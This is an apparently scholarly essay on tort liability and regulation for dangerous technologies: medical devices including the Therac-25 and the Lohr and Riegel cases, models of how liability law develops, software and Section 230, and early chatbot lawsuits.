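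Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market because it could not withdraw them all while the FDA reviewed them. To keep this from giving their makers an advantage over new competitors, Congress also let a manufacturer sell a new device without premarket approval if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. This process is called 510(k), after a section of the statute, and lawyers say the FDA "clears" such devices rather than approving them.

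Clearance took an average of 20 hours. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) cites a congressional finding that nearly 1,000 of roughly the first 1,100 new Class III devices entered the market through clearance. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all classes and approved 32. Congress tightened the clearance process in 1990, and the FDA has since required full approval for most of the high-risk types it used to clear. But clearance is still the usual route for devices that need FDA review.

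The weakness of 510(k) is that it can clear a new device for being equivalent to a bad one. Many of the devices on sale in 1976 had never had a formal safety review, and a device cleared by comparison with one of them could later serve as the comparison for another.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, reached American hospitals through 510(k). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

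The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical locks to guard against a dangerous beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one person had written.

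In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She finished the correction within the eight seconds the software took to set the machine's magnets. The software checked for changes only at the start of that period, so the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manual did not explain. The screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator pressed a key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

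AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital started using the machine again, and within days the same error gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised with the operator until he could type fast enough to trigger the error. A different software error caused another fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987.

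The Therac-20 also contained the Tyler error, but its separate circuits stopped the beam, so the error only blew fuses. The software's good record on older machines was therefore poor evidence that it was safe without those circuits. AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Under Hand's formula for negligence, a probability that low would make almost any precaution look too expensive.

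Neither liability nor regulation provided an effective warning. The first victim sued in November 1985, four months before the first Tyler accident, but in February 1986 AECL still told the Yakima hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Hospitals did not have to report accidents to the FDA until Congress changed the law in 1990. Government auditors found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1 per cent of device-related deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

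Victims or their families sued over several of the overdoses, and Leveson and Turner report settlements in the first victim's case and the Yakima case. In another case, lawyers tried to question the programmer, but the parties settled first. Settlements can compensate people without establishing what a careful software developer should have done. The FDA had more effect once it knew about the Tyler accidents. It made AECL revise its repair plan five times, and the final version included hardware protection that worked independently of the software.

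### *Lohr* and *Riegel*

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as equivalent to older ones. Medtronic, the manufacturer, argued that the 1976 Act blocked her lawsuit.

The Supreme Court disagreed in 1996. It reasoned that clearance was "focused on equivalence, not safety", so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. A lawsuit about the design therefore could not conflict with a federal requirement. The FDA's letter had warned Medtronic not to describe the lead as officially approved. Lohr could also sue over manufacturing and warnings, because the federal rules on these applied to nearly all devices and were too general to displace state law.

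The result was different for a device with premarket approval. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst while Charles Riegel's doctor was using it to widen a blocked artery, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. His case was fairly weak under any liability rule, because the label advised against using the catheter in arteries like his and the doctor had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the limit of eight.

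The Supreme Court ruled against him in 2008, eight to one. It held that approval does impose requirements on a particular device, because the manufacturer must make it almost exactly as its application describes. A jury that found the catheter's design or label defective would in effect impose a different requirement, which the 1976 Act forbids.

Patients can still bring a "parallel" claim, which relies on a state-law duty that matches a federal one. Suppose the FDA approves a catheter with a wall 0.10 millimetres thick. If a catheter bursts, the patient can sue over a wall that the factory made only 0.08 millimetres thick, but not over a 0.10-millimetre wall that proved too thin.

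This path is narrow. The patient has to show that the manufacturer broke a federal rule, but much of the approval file is confidential, and courts disagree about how much detail a patient must give before seeing the company's documents. In *Buckman* (2001), the Supreme Court also barred state lawsuits based solely on a claim that a company deceived the FDA. The patient must therefore find conduct that violated both federal law and an ordinary duty under state law.

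### The case for the trade, and against it

Justice Scalia's main policy argument in *Riegel* was that a jury sees the people a device hurt but not those it helped. Suppose a thin catheter saves 50 of every 1,000 patients and kills 5 by bursting. A thicker one never bursts but cannot reach some arteries, so it saves only 40. The thin catheter saves a net five more lives per 1,000 patients, but the jury hears from the family of somebody it killed. If juries keep awarding damages, the manufacturer may switch to the worse design.

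This is a real danger, but Scalia overstated it. The risk-utility test that many courts use for defective designs requires jurors to consider a product's benefits, including the patients a device saved. They may do so badly, and different juries may disagree.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress had passed the Act to protect patients, and that it knew about the Dalkon Shield lawsuits but gave no sign that it wanted to stop others like them. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but thought the word "requirement" covered lawsuits anyway. Ginsburg also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even a thorough review may miss dangers that appear only after long use. By 2008, the agency had changed its mind and supported Medtronic.

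The best objection is that patients received little in return. American workers who lost the right to sue their employers got a smaller but more certain payment. When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers in 1986, it also set up a no-fault compensation scheme. The 1976 Act provides no compensation for people injured by approved devices. They can sue a careless doctor, but if nobody was careless, they bear the loss themselves.

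Recalls show how often review misses a problem. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) studied 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening or a serious hazard. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices and approved 21. The agency clears far more devices than it approves, so these counts alone don't show that clearance is lax, though critics often use them that way. If 2005 was a typical year, there were about 5 such recalls for every 1,000 clearances and about 130 for every 1,000 approvals.

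That comparison shows that serious problems are fairly common among approved devices, whose victims usually cannot sue. It does not show that approval works worse, because the FDA reserves approval for the most dangerous devices, and many of the recalled devices had entered the market before 2005.

One example is Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a lead (the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart). The FDA approved it in 2004 as a change to an earlier lead, without a new clinical trial. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 by October 2007, when Medtronic stopped selling it because the wires could break and give patients painful shocks or fail to deliver necessary ones. Federal courts relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' claims, but Medtronic still settled with thousands of patients in 2010 for $268 million.

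DePuy withdrew its ASR artificial hips in 2010. Most American patients had a cleared version, so DePuy could not use the same defence, and in 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to roughly 8,000 patients. *Riegel* probably explains much of the gap between the settlements, but it cannot explain all of it because the injuries were different.

### Does liability discourage new devices?

Scalia suggested that Congress had worried that patients would suffer for lack of new devices if juries in fifty states could judge every innovation. In *Punishing Robots* (2019), Galasso and Luo review the few large statistical studies of liability and innovation, including two of their own.

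They begin with a simple model. Let b be the expected profit from a technology, r the probability that it injures somebody, and H the expected liability cost of an injury. The firm's effort to develop a new technology N to replace an old one O is

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H.

A higher H reduces the firm's effort, x, if the new device is riskier than the old one, and increases it if the new device is safer. For example, suppose the new device would earn 0.1 more than the old one. If it adds 0.1 to the probability of injury, raising H from 0.5 to 1 cuts effort from 0.05 to zero. If it reduces the probability by 0.1, the same change raises effort from 0.15 to 0.2. Liability can therefore affect both which devices firms invent and how many.

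Their study of implants concerns the suppliers of raw materials. Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants, which began to fail in large numbers in the late 1980s. It went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million, though it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material. In response, many other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

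Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, whose suppliers did not face the new risk. They excluded the kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits. Before 1990, patents in both groups grew in parallel. Implant patents then fell immediately relative to the others, and the gap widened over the next five years. Galasso and Luo describe the fall as substantial but give no percentage in the chapter. In 1998 Congress exempted most suppliers of implant materials from liability, provided they had no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implant.

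This is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits can suppress useful work, and the parallel trends make other explanations less likely. But the study measures patents rather than patients treated, and DuPont's problem was the cost of defending lawsuits it won. That supports protecting suppliers from weak claims more than protecting the manufacturer of a faulty device.

The other evidence is mixed. In a second study, Galasso and Luo found that states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases had 15 per cent fewer medical device patents on average. Doctors who faced less liability were probably less interested in buying equipment that helped them avoid mistakes. Viscusi and Moore, who studied large manufacturers in the early 1980s, found that firms with higher expected liability costs spent more on research, except when those costs were very high.

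### Warning the doctor

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. But under the learned intermediary rule, which courts apply to prescription drugs and most medical devices, a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. The doctor knows the patient's condition and decides which risks to explain. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient can sue the doctor.

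The Washington Supreme Court limited this rule in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017). Intuitive makes the da Vinci robot, which a surgeon controls from a console to operate through small cuts. In September 2008, Dr Scott Bildsten used it to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. Bildsten had removed 80 to 100 prostates by ordinary surgery, but this was his first unsupervised robotic prostate removal.

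Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index under 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations. Because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. Afterwards he was incontinent and could no longer walk unaided, and he died about four years later.

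The doctors and the hospital settled. A jury then cleared Intuitive, finding that the company had warned Bildsten adequately. The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial, ruling that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which owned the robot and decided who could use it. The judges compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The hospital let surgeons operate alone after two supervised operations. Other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons did not feel confident until they had done 150 to 250.

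Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of the law. The doctor is best placed to choose a patient's treatment, as the state's hospital association argued, but the hospital was deciding how much practice a surgeon needed. Causation is a more serious difficulty. Bildsten had the warnings and went ahead anyway, so it is uncertain whether warning the hospital would have saved Taylor. The court accepted that a new jury could consider whether the surgeon's own negligence relieved Intuitive of liability.

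The FDA had cleared the da Vinci rather than approving it, so *Riegel* did not block the case. A similar claim about the warnings on an approved device would probably have failed.

### Devices that use AI

By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries. Most of them help doctors read medical images, and well over nine in ten reached the market through 510(k). *Lohr* therefore applies to more of these devices than *Riegel* does, so most of their makers can still be sued in state courts over design and warnings.

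Villasenor, writing for Brookings, imagines such a lawsuit over a program that looks for abnormalities in MRI scans and works well on sharp images but is unreliable on blurred ones. If the manufacturer does not tell the buyer about this weakness, a patient whose diagnosis was missed could sue for failure to warn. If the program also keeps learning from the scans it reads, it might get better at finding some abnormalities but worse at finding others. The patient could then argue that the original design was defective because it allowed this. The learned intermediary rule fits this situation poorly, because radiologists can't warn patients about a change they haven't been told about.

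Software that changes after sale also fits badly with a system that reviews a device once, before sale. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. For instance, the maker of a program that detects strokes might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A version that passed would need no new application, but the plan would not cover a version that also looked for tumours.

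The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In January 2025 it proposed broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives, including monitoring after sale. A year later it relaxed its oversight of some software that advises doctors and some wellness products, such as wearable monitors. Products that the FDA does not review cannot gain *Riegel*'s protection, so looser regulation makes accountability depend more on lawsuits.

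The plans may create new disputes over the few AI devices that have full approval. A change that follows the plan will probably share the original device's protection from lawsuits, but one that violates the plan could support a parallel claim if the patient can find out which software version was running and how the manufacturer tested it.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposes using medical device law as a model for AI in general. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she argues that regulators should rely less on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards, because AI systems change with use. She would keep products liability alongside regulation, partly because lawsuits uncover information about dangers that regulators can then act on. She thinks liability is especially important while the new monitoring system is still being built.

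The history of devices gives this proposal some support. Hospitals contacted AECL about suspected Therac-25 overdoses, but the company had no proper system for following up, and better monitoring might have prevented some of the later overdoses. However, the Therac-25 lawsuits uncovered little in time to help, and *Riegel* barred many lawsuits over the devices that the FDA examines most closely. Anyone copying device law for AI would have to decide whether to copy this limit on lawsuits, and several AI bills in Congress have raised the same question.

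Approval is also harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The FDA judges a catheter for the uses on its label, and it could do the same for a program that reads MRI scans. A chatbot that answers medical questions, writes software and gives legal advice has no comparable list of uses. Galasso and Luo add that a central regulator would make liability more predictable. But they say it might set standards before it knew enough about a fast-changing technology, and then find them hard to change.

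## What scholars have inferred from the record, 2012–2026

Once driverless cars looked likely, legal scholars began searching the history of older machines for patterns. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, described five things that tend to happen when courts apply tort law to an invention. Gifford (2018) proposed a model of how technology determines which liability rule the law adopts.

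### Five patterns in how courts treat inventions

Graham argues that the earliest lawsuits over an invention may be unlike later ones, yet produce rules that last surprisingly long. Many of the first American lawsuits over cars involved frightened horses. By 1910, courts in several states had decided that a car was not dangerous in itself and that its owner was liable only for negligence. Most courts still applied that rule in 1930, when cars killed more than 30,000 Americans. Later judges may have kept the rule because they thought it was right, so its survival doesn't prove that the early cases constrained them.

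Courts also tend to choose analogies by outward form, and these analogies do not last. American law treated written defamation (libel) more severely than spoken defamation (slander), for which a victim usually had to prove a specific financial loss. Radio fit neither category. In *Hartmann v. Winchell* (1947), New York's highest court decided that a broadcast was libel because the columnist Walter Winchell had read it from a script. His listeners could not see the script, and the same words would have done as much harm without one. Nine years later, another New York court decided that an improvised remark on television was also libel.

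It can also be hard to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from its benefits. Early airbags had to inflate with enough force to stop an unbelted adult, and that force could kill a small child. US officials attribute more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to airbags, but estimate that airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. Less force would have prevented some of those deaths but might also have reduced the number of lives saved, so a court could not treat the force as simply a flaw.

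Early adopters often find it harder to recover damages than people injured once the technology is common. James Johnson bought a Cadillac in 1909, and a front wheel with rotten spokes collapsed while he was driving it. In 1915 a federal appeals court held that Cadillac owed him nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer. A year later MacPherson won his very similar case against Buick. The federal court reversed its position in 1919, ten years after Johnson's accident.

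Graham also argues that lawsuits may be scarce for a long time because victims and their lawyers do not know whether they have a claim. Asbestos is an extreme example. American factories and shipyards used it heavily from the early twentieth century, but its manufacturers did not lose a major case in an appeals court until 1973, to an insulation worker named Clarence Borel. By 2002 about 730,000 Americans had filed claims. Legal uncertainty explains only part of this delay, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear and workers' compensation usually prevented victims from suing their employers.

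Graham does not claim that every invention follows these tendencies. The last two imply that a shortage of lawsuits in a technology's first years is weak evidence that the technology is harmless or that victims have an adequate remedy.

### Gifford's four factors

Gifford wanted to explain why the law chooses one of three rules: negligence, strict liability, or no-fault compensation with limited damages. His model has four factors, which are how often a technology injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard it is for them to prove a claim, and how useful the technology is. He combines the first three in a simple relation:

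total liability exposure = number of paid claims × average size of a paid claim

Not every injury leads to a payment, because some victims never sue and others cannot prove their case. Suppose a machine injures 10,000 people a year, one in ten receives a payment, and the average payment is $20,000. The industry's exposure is 1,000 × $20,000, or $20 million. A more powerful version injures the same number of people more severely, so the average payment doubles to $40,000. Badly hurt people are also more likely to sue, so one in five now receives a payment. Exposure rises to 2,000 × $40,000, or $80 million.

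A judge who values the industry might make claims harder to win because its liabilities have quadrupled. But 8,000 victims still receive nothing, and their injuries are worse than before, which is a good reason to make claims easier to win. This is why Gifford says that greater frequency or severity of injuries can push the law in either direction.

Difficulty of proof has a more definite effect. If victims can't show who was careless, the case for dropping the requirement to prove carelessness is stronger. Whether strict liability or no-fault compensation replaces it depends on how much proof costs relative to the size of the claim. Spending $50,000 on engineers makes sense for a $1 million injury but not for a $15,000 one. Gifford therefore associates strict liability with large claims, such as those over badly made products, and no-fault schemes with smaller claims that are expensive to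 prove.

A machine's usefulness is generally a reason to require fault or limit damages. Henderson (2016) argues that keeping negligence as the general standard shows that tort law accommodates innovation, because people who take reasonable risks do not necessarily have to pay for the harm they cause. If he is right, usefulness helps explain why negligence is the usual starting point, but it is less helpful in explaining why the law moved away from negligence for some useful machines and not for others.

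The model's main weakness is that its factors have no set weights. Difficulty of proof and usefulness normally support opposite outcomes, while frequency and severity can support either. Almost any outcome is therefore consistent with the model unless we know the weights beforehand. Gifford partly concedes this when he calls the weighing "inherently a political choice".

### Testing the model on four machines

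The table below uses British law for railways and American law for the other machines.

| Machine | First serious harm | First statute | Liability rule | Who paid | Who inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1830 | 1840 | Negligence; no-fault compensation for workers from 1897 | Companies at fault, otherwise victims; employers after 1897 | Board of Trade |
| Boilers | 1816 | 1838 | Negligence, presumed after steamboat explosions until 1871 | Mostly victims; insurers for insured boilers | Federal inspectors on steamboats; insurers and states on land |
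| Motor cars | 1899 | 1901 | Negligence for drivers, with no-fault in some states from 1971; products liability for manufacturers | Mainly drivers' insurers | Manufacturers, under federal standards from 1966 |
| Medical devices | 1896 | 1938 | Products liability, but few lawsuits allowed over approved devices | Manufacturers; often patients themselves if the device had approval | FDA, from 1976 |

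The first dates mark well-known early injuries. A locomotive killed the politician William Huskisson at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and the steamboat *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River in 1816. In 1899 an electric taxi hit Henry Bliss as he got off a New York streetcar, and he died the next day. Doctors and their patients began reporting X-ray burns in 1896, within months of the discovery of X-rays.

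The first statute came 10 years after the first serious harm for railways, 22 for boilers, 2 for cars and 42 for devices. These numbers are not very informative, because the early statutes often did little about the main problem. Connecticut's 1901 law set speed limits for cars but did nothing to ensure that motorists could pay their victims. Massachusetts began requiring insurance 28 years after Bliss's death, and federal safety standards for cars took 67 years. Effective steamboat inspections took 36 years, and British railway workers could not get compensation without proof of fault for 67.

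The length of a regulatory lag also depends on the starting date. The approval requirement for medical devices came 80 years after the first X-ray burns, but only about five years after the Dalkon Shield went on sale. For newer technologies, *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013) gives estimates ranging from more than five years for high-frequency trading to about 30 for computer hacking. Counting statutes also misses changes made by judges. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* points out that American courts built strict products liability mostly without legislation. The record doesn't support a forecast that AI law will arrive after a typical number of years.

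Gifford's model fits British and American railways if usefulness outweighed the other factors only until late in the nineteenth century. But locomotives had not become less useful by the time of workers' compensation. Gifford attributes the American reform partly to employers' fear that the fellow-servant rule would collapse. This is a good explanation, but it depends on a political calculation that nobody could have inferred from the machines. Prussia's strict rule is also hard to explain with the model.

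Boilers are a useful test of Gifford's model because he does not apply it to them. Steamboat explosions were severe and extremely hard to explain, so the model predicts that difficulty of proof would move the law away from negligence. Congress moved it partway by presuming that the owner had been negligent. But New York's highest court still required proof of fault for factory boilers in *Losee v. Buchanan*, even though they were just as dangerous and useful. The model can't explain why the law treated the two kinds of boiler differently.

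Cars fit the model better. Claims were numerous and mostly fairly small, and fault was expensive to prove, so the model points towards no-fault compensation. But only a minority of American states adopted it, even though people drove much the same cars in all of them. Gifford treats routine settlements in the other states as close to no-fault, which makes the model hard to refute, because a state counts in its favour whether or not it adopted no-fault.

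Medical devices fit the model worst. Lora Lohr could sue over her pacemaker lead but Charles Riegel could not sue over his catheter, although both devices were useful and could kill a patient if they failed. The outcome depended on FDA procedure, which is not one of the model's four factors. Riegel had no lawsuit and no compensation scheme, a result that none of the model's three rules covers.

Gifford deliberately limits his model to whether victims must prove fault and whether they can recover full damages. That leaves out boiler inspection, compulsory car insurance and the approval of medical devices, which mattered at least as much as the liability rule. The model provides good questions to ask about a new technology, but it mostly explains liability rules after they have been chosen.

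Other scholars base their forecasts on a single episode. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* calls workers' compensation the most far-reaching tort reform ever adopted and argues that automated vehicles need a new legal regime too. It also says workers' compensation promotes safety better than tort law did, although the German scheme did little to limit accidents. *Commuting to Mars*, a reply to law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin's similar proposal, objects that a scheme designed around how people use cars today could fail if that use changes.

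Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* looked instead at autopilot in aircraft and cruise control in cars. It found that the law continued to focus on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work, and concluded that driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis. Scholars can cite real history to predict either a new liability regime or continuity, so their forecasts depend largely on which machines they choose to study.

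### What the four machines leave out

Railways, boilers, cars and medical devices are a biased sample. People remember how the law treated them because they injured many people and got their own laws. Suppose legislatures wrote special laws for four of 20 dangerous inventions and left the rest to the general law. Anyone who studied only those four would conclude that dangerous inventions always get special laws, when only one in five did.

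Products that injure people don't always become heavily regulated. Falls from ladders kill hundreds of Americans a year. Workplace rules cover ladders used on the job, but for household ladders the United States relies mainly on voluntary standards and ordinary products liability. Ladders are familiar and a fall usually hurts one person, so such accidents rarely cause public alarm like that which followed the *Moselle* explosion.

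Software is a more important omission. It became part of almost every business, but its makers never took on anything like the liability of car manufacturers. Gifford cites a 2008 survey by Michael Scott that found no reported decision holding a software vendor strictly liable. *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (Glancy, Peterson and Graham, 2016) explains that software had so little effect on tort law because programming decisions had rarely injured anyone, according to excerpts published in *Legal Considerations for Driverless Vehicles* (Marflak, 2017). Most software failures instead cause losses of money, time or data, which two legal rules make hard to recover.

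Under the economic loss rule, a person who suffers only a financial loss, without an injury or damage to other property, generally cannot sue for negligence or under products liability. Courts worry that financial losses spread without any obvious limit, from a shop that can't open to its suppliers and their employees. They also think businesses can divide such losses in advance by contract. If a faulty program wipes out a shop's orders and costs it $40,000 in sales, the shop will usually have to rely on its contract with the software company.

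Software licences usually protect the company that sells the program by disclaiming most promises about quality and limiting damages to the program's price. Mortenson, a construction firm, used Timberline's software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court still enforced a licence term that limited damages to the fee Mortenson had paid.

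Forty years earlier, in *Henningsen*, New Jersey's highest court had refused to enforce similar small print for a car. The cases differ mainly in the kind of harm. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales in nearly every American state, courts presume that it is unfair for a seller of consumer goods to limit damages for personal injury, but they don't presume this for commercial losses.

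Congress made the same distinction in 1999, when companies feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits. The Y2K Act made plaintiffs give notice and allow time for repairs before suing, and it limited some damages. It did not apply to claims for personal injury or death.

Internet platforms received even stronger protection. In 1995 a New York judge held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened what users posted. A service that did not try to remove offensive messages would have been safer from liability. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

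Courts read Section 230 broadly. Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, an anonymous user of America Online advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but soon he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued America Online for being slow to remove the messages. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company even after he had complained. Zeran could still sue whoever wrote the messages, but nobody knew who that was.

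Platforms therefore followed the opposite pattern from the four machines. A judge applied general law to a new technology, and the legislature then reduced liability rather than adding to it. We can infer little from a new statute about whether victims will be better off.

Still, these counterexamples have limits. Sharkey (2023) notes that courts can present dramatic expansions of tort liability in the language of old precedents, and discusses *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003) as an example. In that case, a domain name registrar relied on a forged letter and transferred sex.com to the forger. A federal appeals court held that a domain name is property, so its owner could sue the registrar for conversion, the tort of wrongly taking or disposing of someone's property, without proving carelessness.

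Software makers also lose most of their legal protection when their products physically injure people. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after hearing evidence that faulty throttle software had made the car accelerate. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. Three young men had died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour, and their parents argued that the feature encouraged fast driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Snap's own design rather than anything a user had written.

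The distinction between physical injury and other kinds of harm therefore matters more than the one between machines and software. So the history of the four machines is a reasonable guide to AI that injures people, but a poor guide to AI that loses their money or damages their reputation.

### What the model predicts for AI

AI can do all of these things, so Gifford's model gives more than one prediction for it. If a robot crushes a stranger's hand, the injury is severe, the cause may be hard to prove, and the technology is useful. Those facts favour strict liability or a no-fault scheme, and Gifford expects something like workers' compensation for self-driving cars.

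The prediction for financial losses is less clear. Suppose an AI bookkeeping agent makes the same mistake for 1,000 small businesses, costing each $400. Proving what went wrong would cost $50,000, so no business sues on its own. The losses total $400,000, but the developer pays nothing. In Gifford's model, the high cost of proof relative to each claim is an argument for no-fault compensation, but the developer has no reason to agree to a scheme that would make it start paying.

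If AI companies behave as American employers did before workers' compensation, they are most likely to support a compensation scheme after losing expensive cases or when they expect to lose them. Until then, the history of software suggests that customers will bear most small financial losses unless they can sue as a group or a legislature intervenes.

The model's prediction also depends on who is hurt. A customer may have accepted a contract that limits damages, but a pedestrian or a person whom a chatbot defames has usually not agreed to any such limit. Section 230 may protect developers less than it protected America Online, because it covers information that someone else provided, and a chatbot generates its own answers.

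Records could make proof much easier. Gifford expects accidents between self-driving cars to be much harder to sort out without event recorders. An AI agent's logs could similarly show which instructions it received and what it did next, if the developer keeps them and the victim can get them. But the logs may not show why the agent acted as it did, which the victim might need to know to prove negligence.

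Usefulness is the factor most open to argument. Courts and legislatures act on how useful they believe a technology is, and that belief can change well before the technology does. In Gifford's account of products liability, for example, courts focused on the difficulty of proof until the 1970s and legislatures focused on the burden to business in the 1980s, while factories still made much the same goods.

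If Graham is right, the order in which cases reach the courts will matter too. A judge deciding whether a chatbot's conversation is a product or speech may have no reason to think about an agent that transfers money or runs a chemical plant. Later courts could apply that judge's rule to such agents because they use the same kind of model. New York's judges did something similar when they decided a radio case by asking whether the speaker had a script.

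## The claim that existing law suffices, tested on chatbot lawsuits, 2023–2026

The first large group of lawsuits over injuries from foundation models involves chatbots. Many of the cases are about users who died by suicide or developed delusions. The plaintiffs rely mostly on law that predates chatbots, so their cases are a good test of whether existing law is enough.

### The case for doing less

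Dickinson makes the fullest argument that existing law suffices. He thinks general rules adapt well because they concern wrongs rather than tools. It makes no legal difference whether a robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun. New technologies nevertheless tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and he considers the legislation the larger danger.

One of his main examples is the elevator. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform at a New York exhibition and had an assistant cut the rope. His safety brake caught the platform within inches. The public stayed nervous, and a department store that installed a passenger elevator in 1857 had to remove it because customers would not get in. Courts mostly applied ordinary negligence law to elevator accidents. Builders and owners had to take reasonable care, and following trade custom was not a complete defence.

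Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of them silly. Many states banned anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator faster than 200 feet a minute (about 2.3 miles an hour). New York banned women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson gives several reasons to expect bad statutes. Legislators cannot know enough about a fast-changing technology to write good rules for it. Large companies have the most influence over the rules and can best afford to comply. When Mississippi made social media platforms check users' ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there. Agency rules also change so slowly that outdated ones stay in force.

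Most of these reasonable worries apply to lawsuits too. A judge usually knows no more about training a model than a regulator does. Small companies can't easily afford litigation either, as DuPont's $40 million bill for winning the jaw-implant cases suggests. The one advantage of courts is that a trial judge's mistake binds only the parties, and other judges can decline to repeat it.

Two cases in Dickinson's footnotes also weaken the elevator example, because the plaintiffs lost both. In 1880 a New York court rejected a negligence claim by a man who had fallen into an open elevator shaft, because nobody could show how the door had come to be open. In 1895 Wisconsin's highest court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer for lack of privity, the same ground that had protected the makers of Losee's boiler. Some early statutes directly addressed the danger in the New York case by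 requiring automatic doors. Dickinson shows that legislatures wrote some foolish rules, but does not show that negligence law kept passengers safe or compensated them.

### Old law applied to false statements

Dickinson's argument is more convincing for defamation. A Georgia court held in 1983 that a telephone company could be liable for misprinting a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Nobody had meant to write the misprint, but liability required only that the company be at fault in publishing a harmful falsehood. The same reasoning can cover a chatbot's false statement that someone committed a crime.

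Another Georgia court applied this law in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. Existing law was enough to decide this case. A case in which someone lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot would be a harder test.

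Dickinson lists several options for accidents in which nobody can identify a fault. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance. They could impose strict liability, use *res ipsa loquitur*, or compare an AI system's safety record with the average for people and other AI systems doing the same task. He does not choose among them. His position is therefore easy to defend but not very informative, since the victim would recover nothing if courts made no change and full damages if they adopted strict liability.

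### Two defences of tort law

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, makes a similar case from particular doctrines, including foreseeability. Few people could have predicted that a chatbot would persuade a particular man that his mother was spying on him, but it is easy to predict that a chatbot that agrees with its users will sometimes reinforce delusions. Courts can describe the risk either way. Lior wants them to use the broader description because companies sell systems that they know sometimes pursue the wrong goals.

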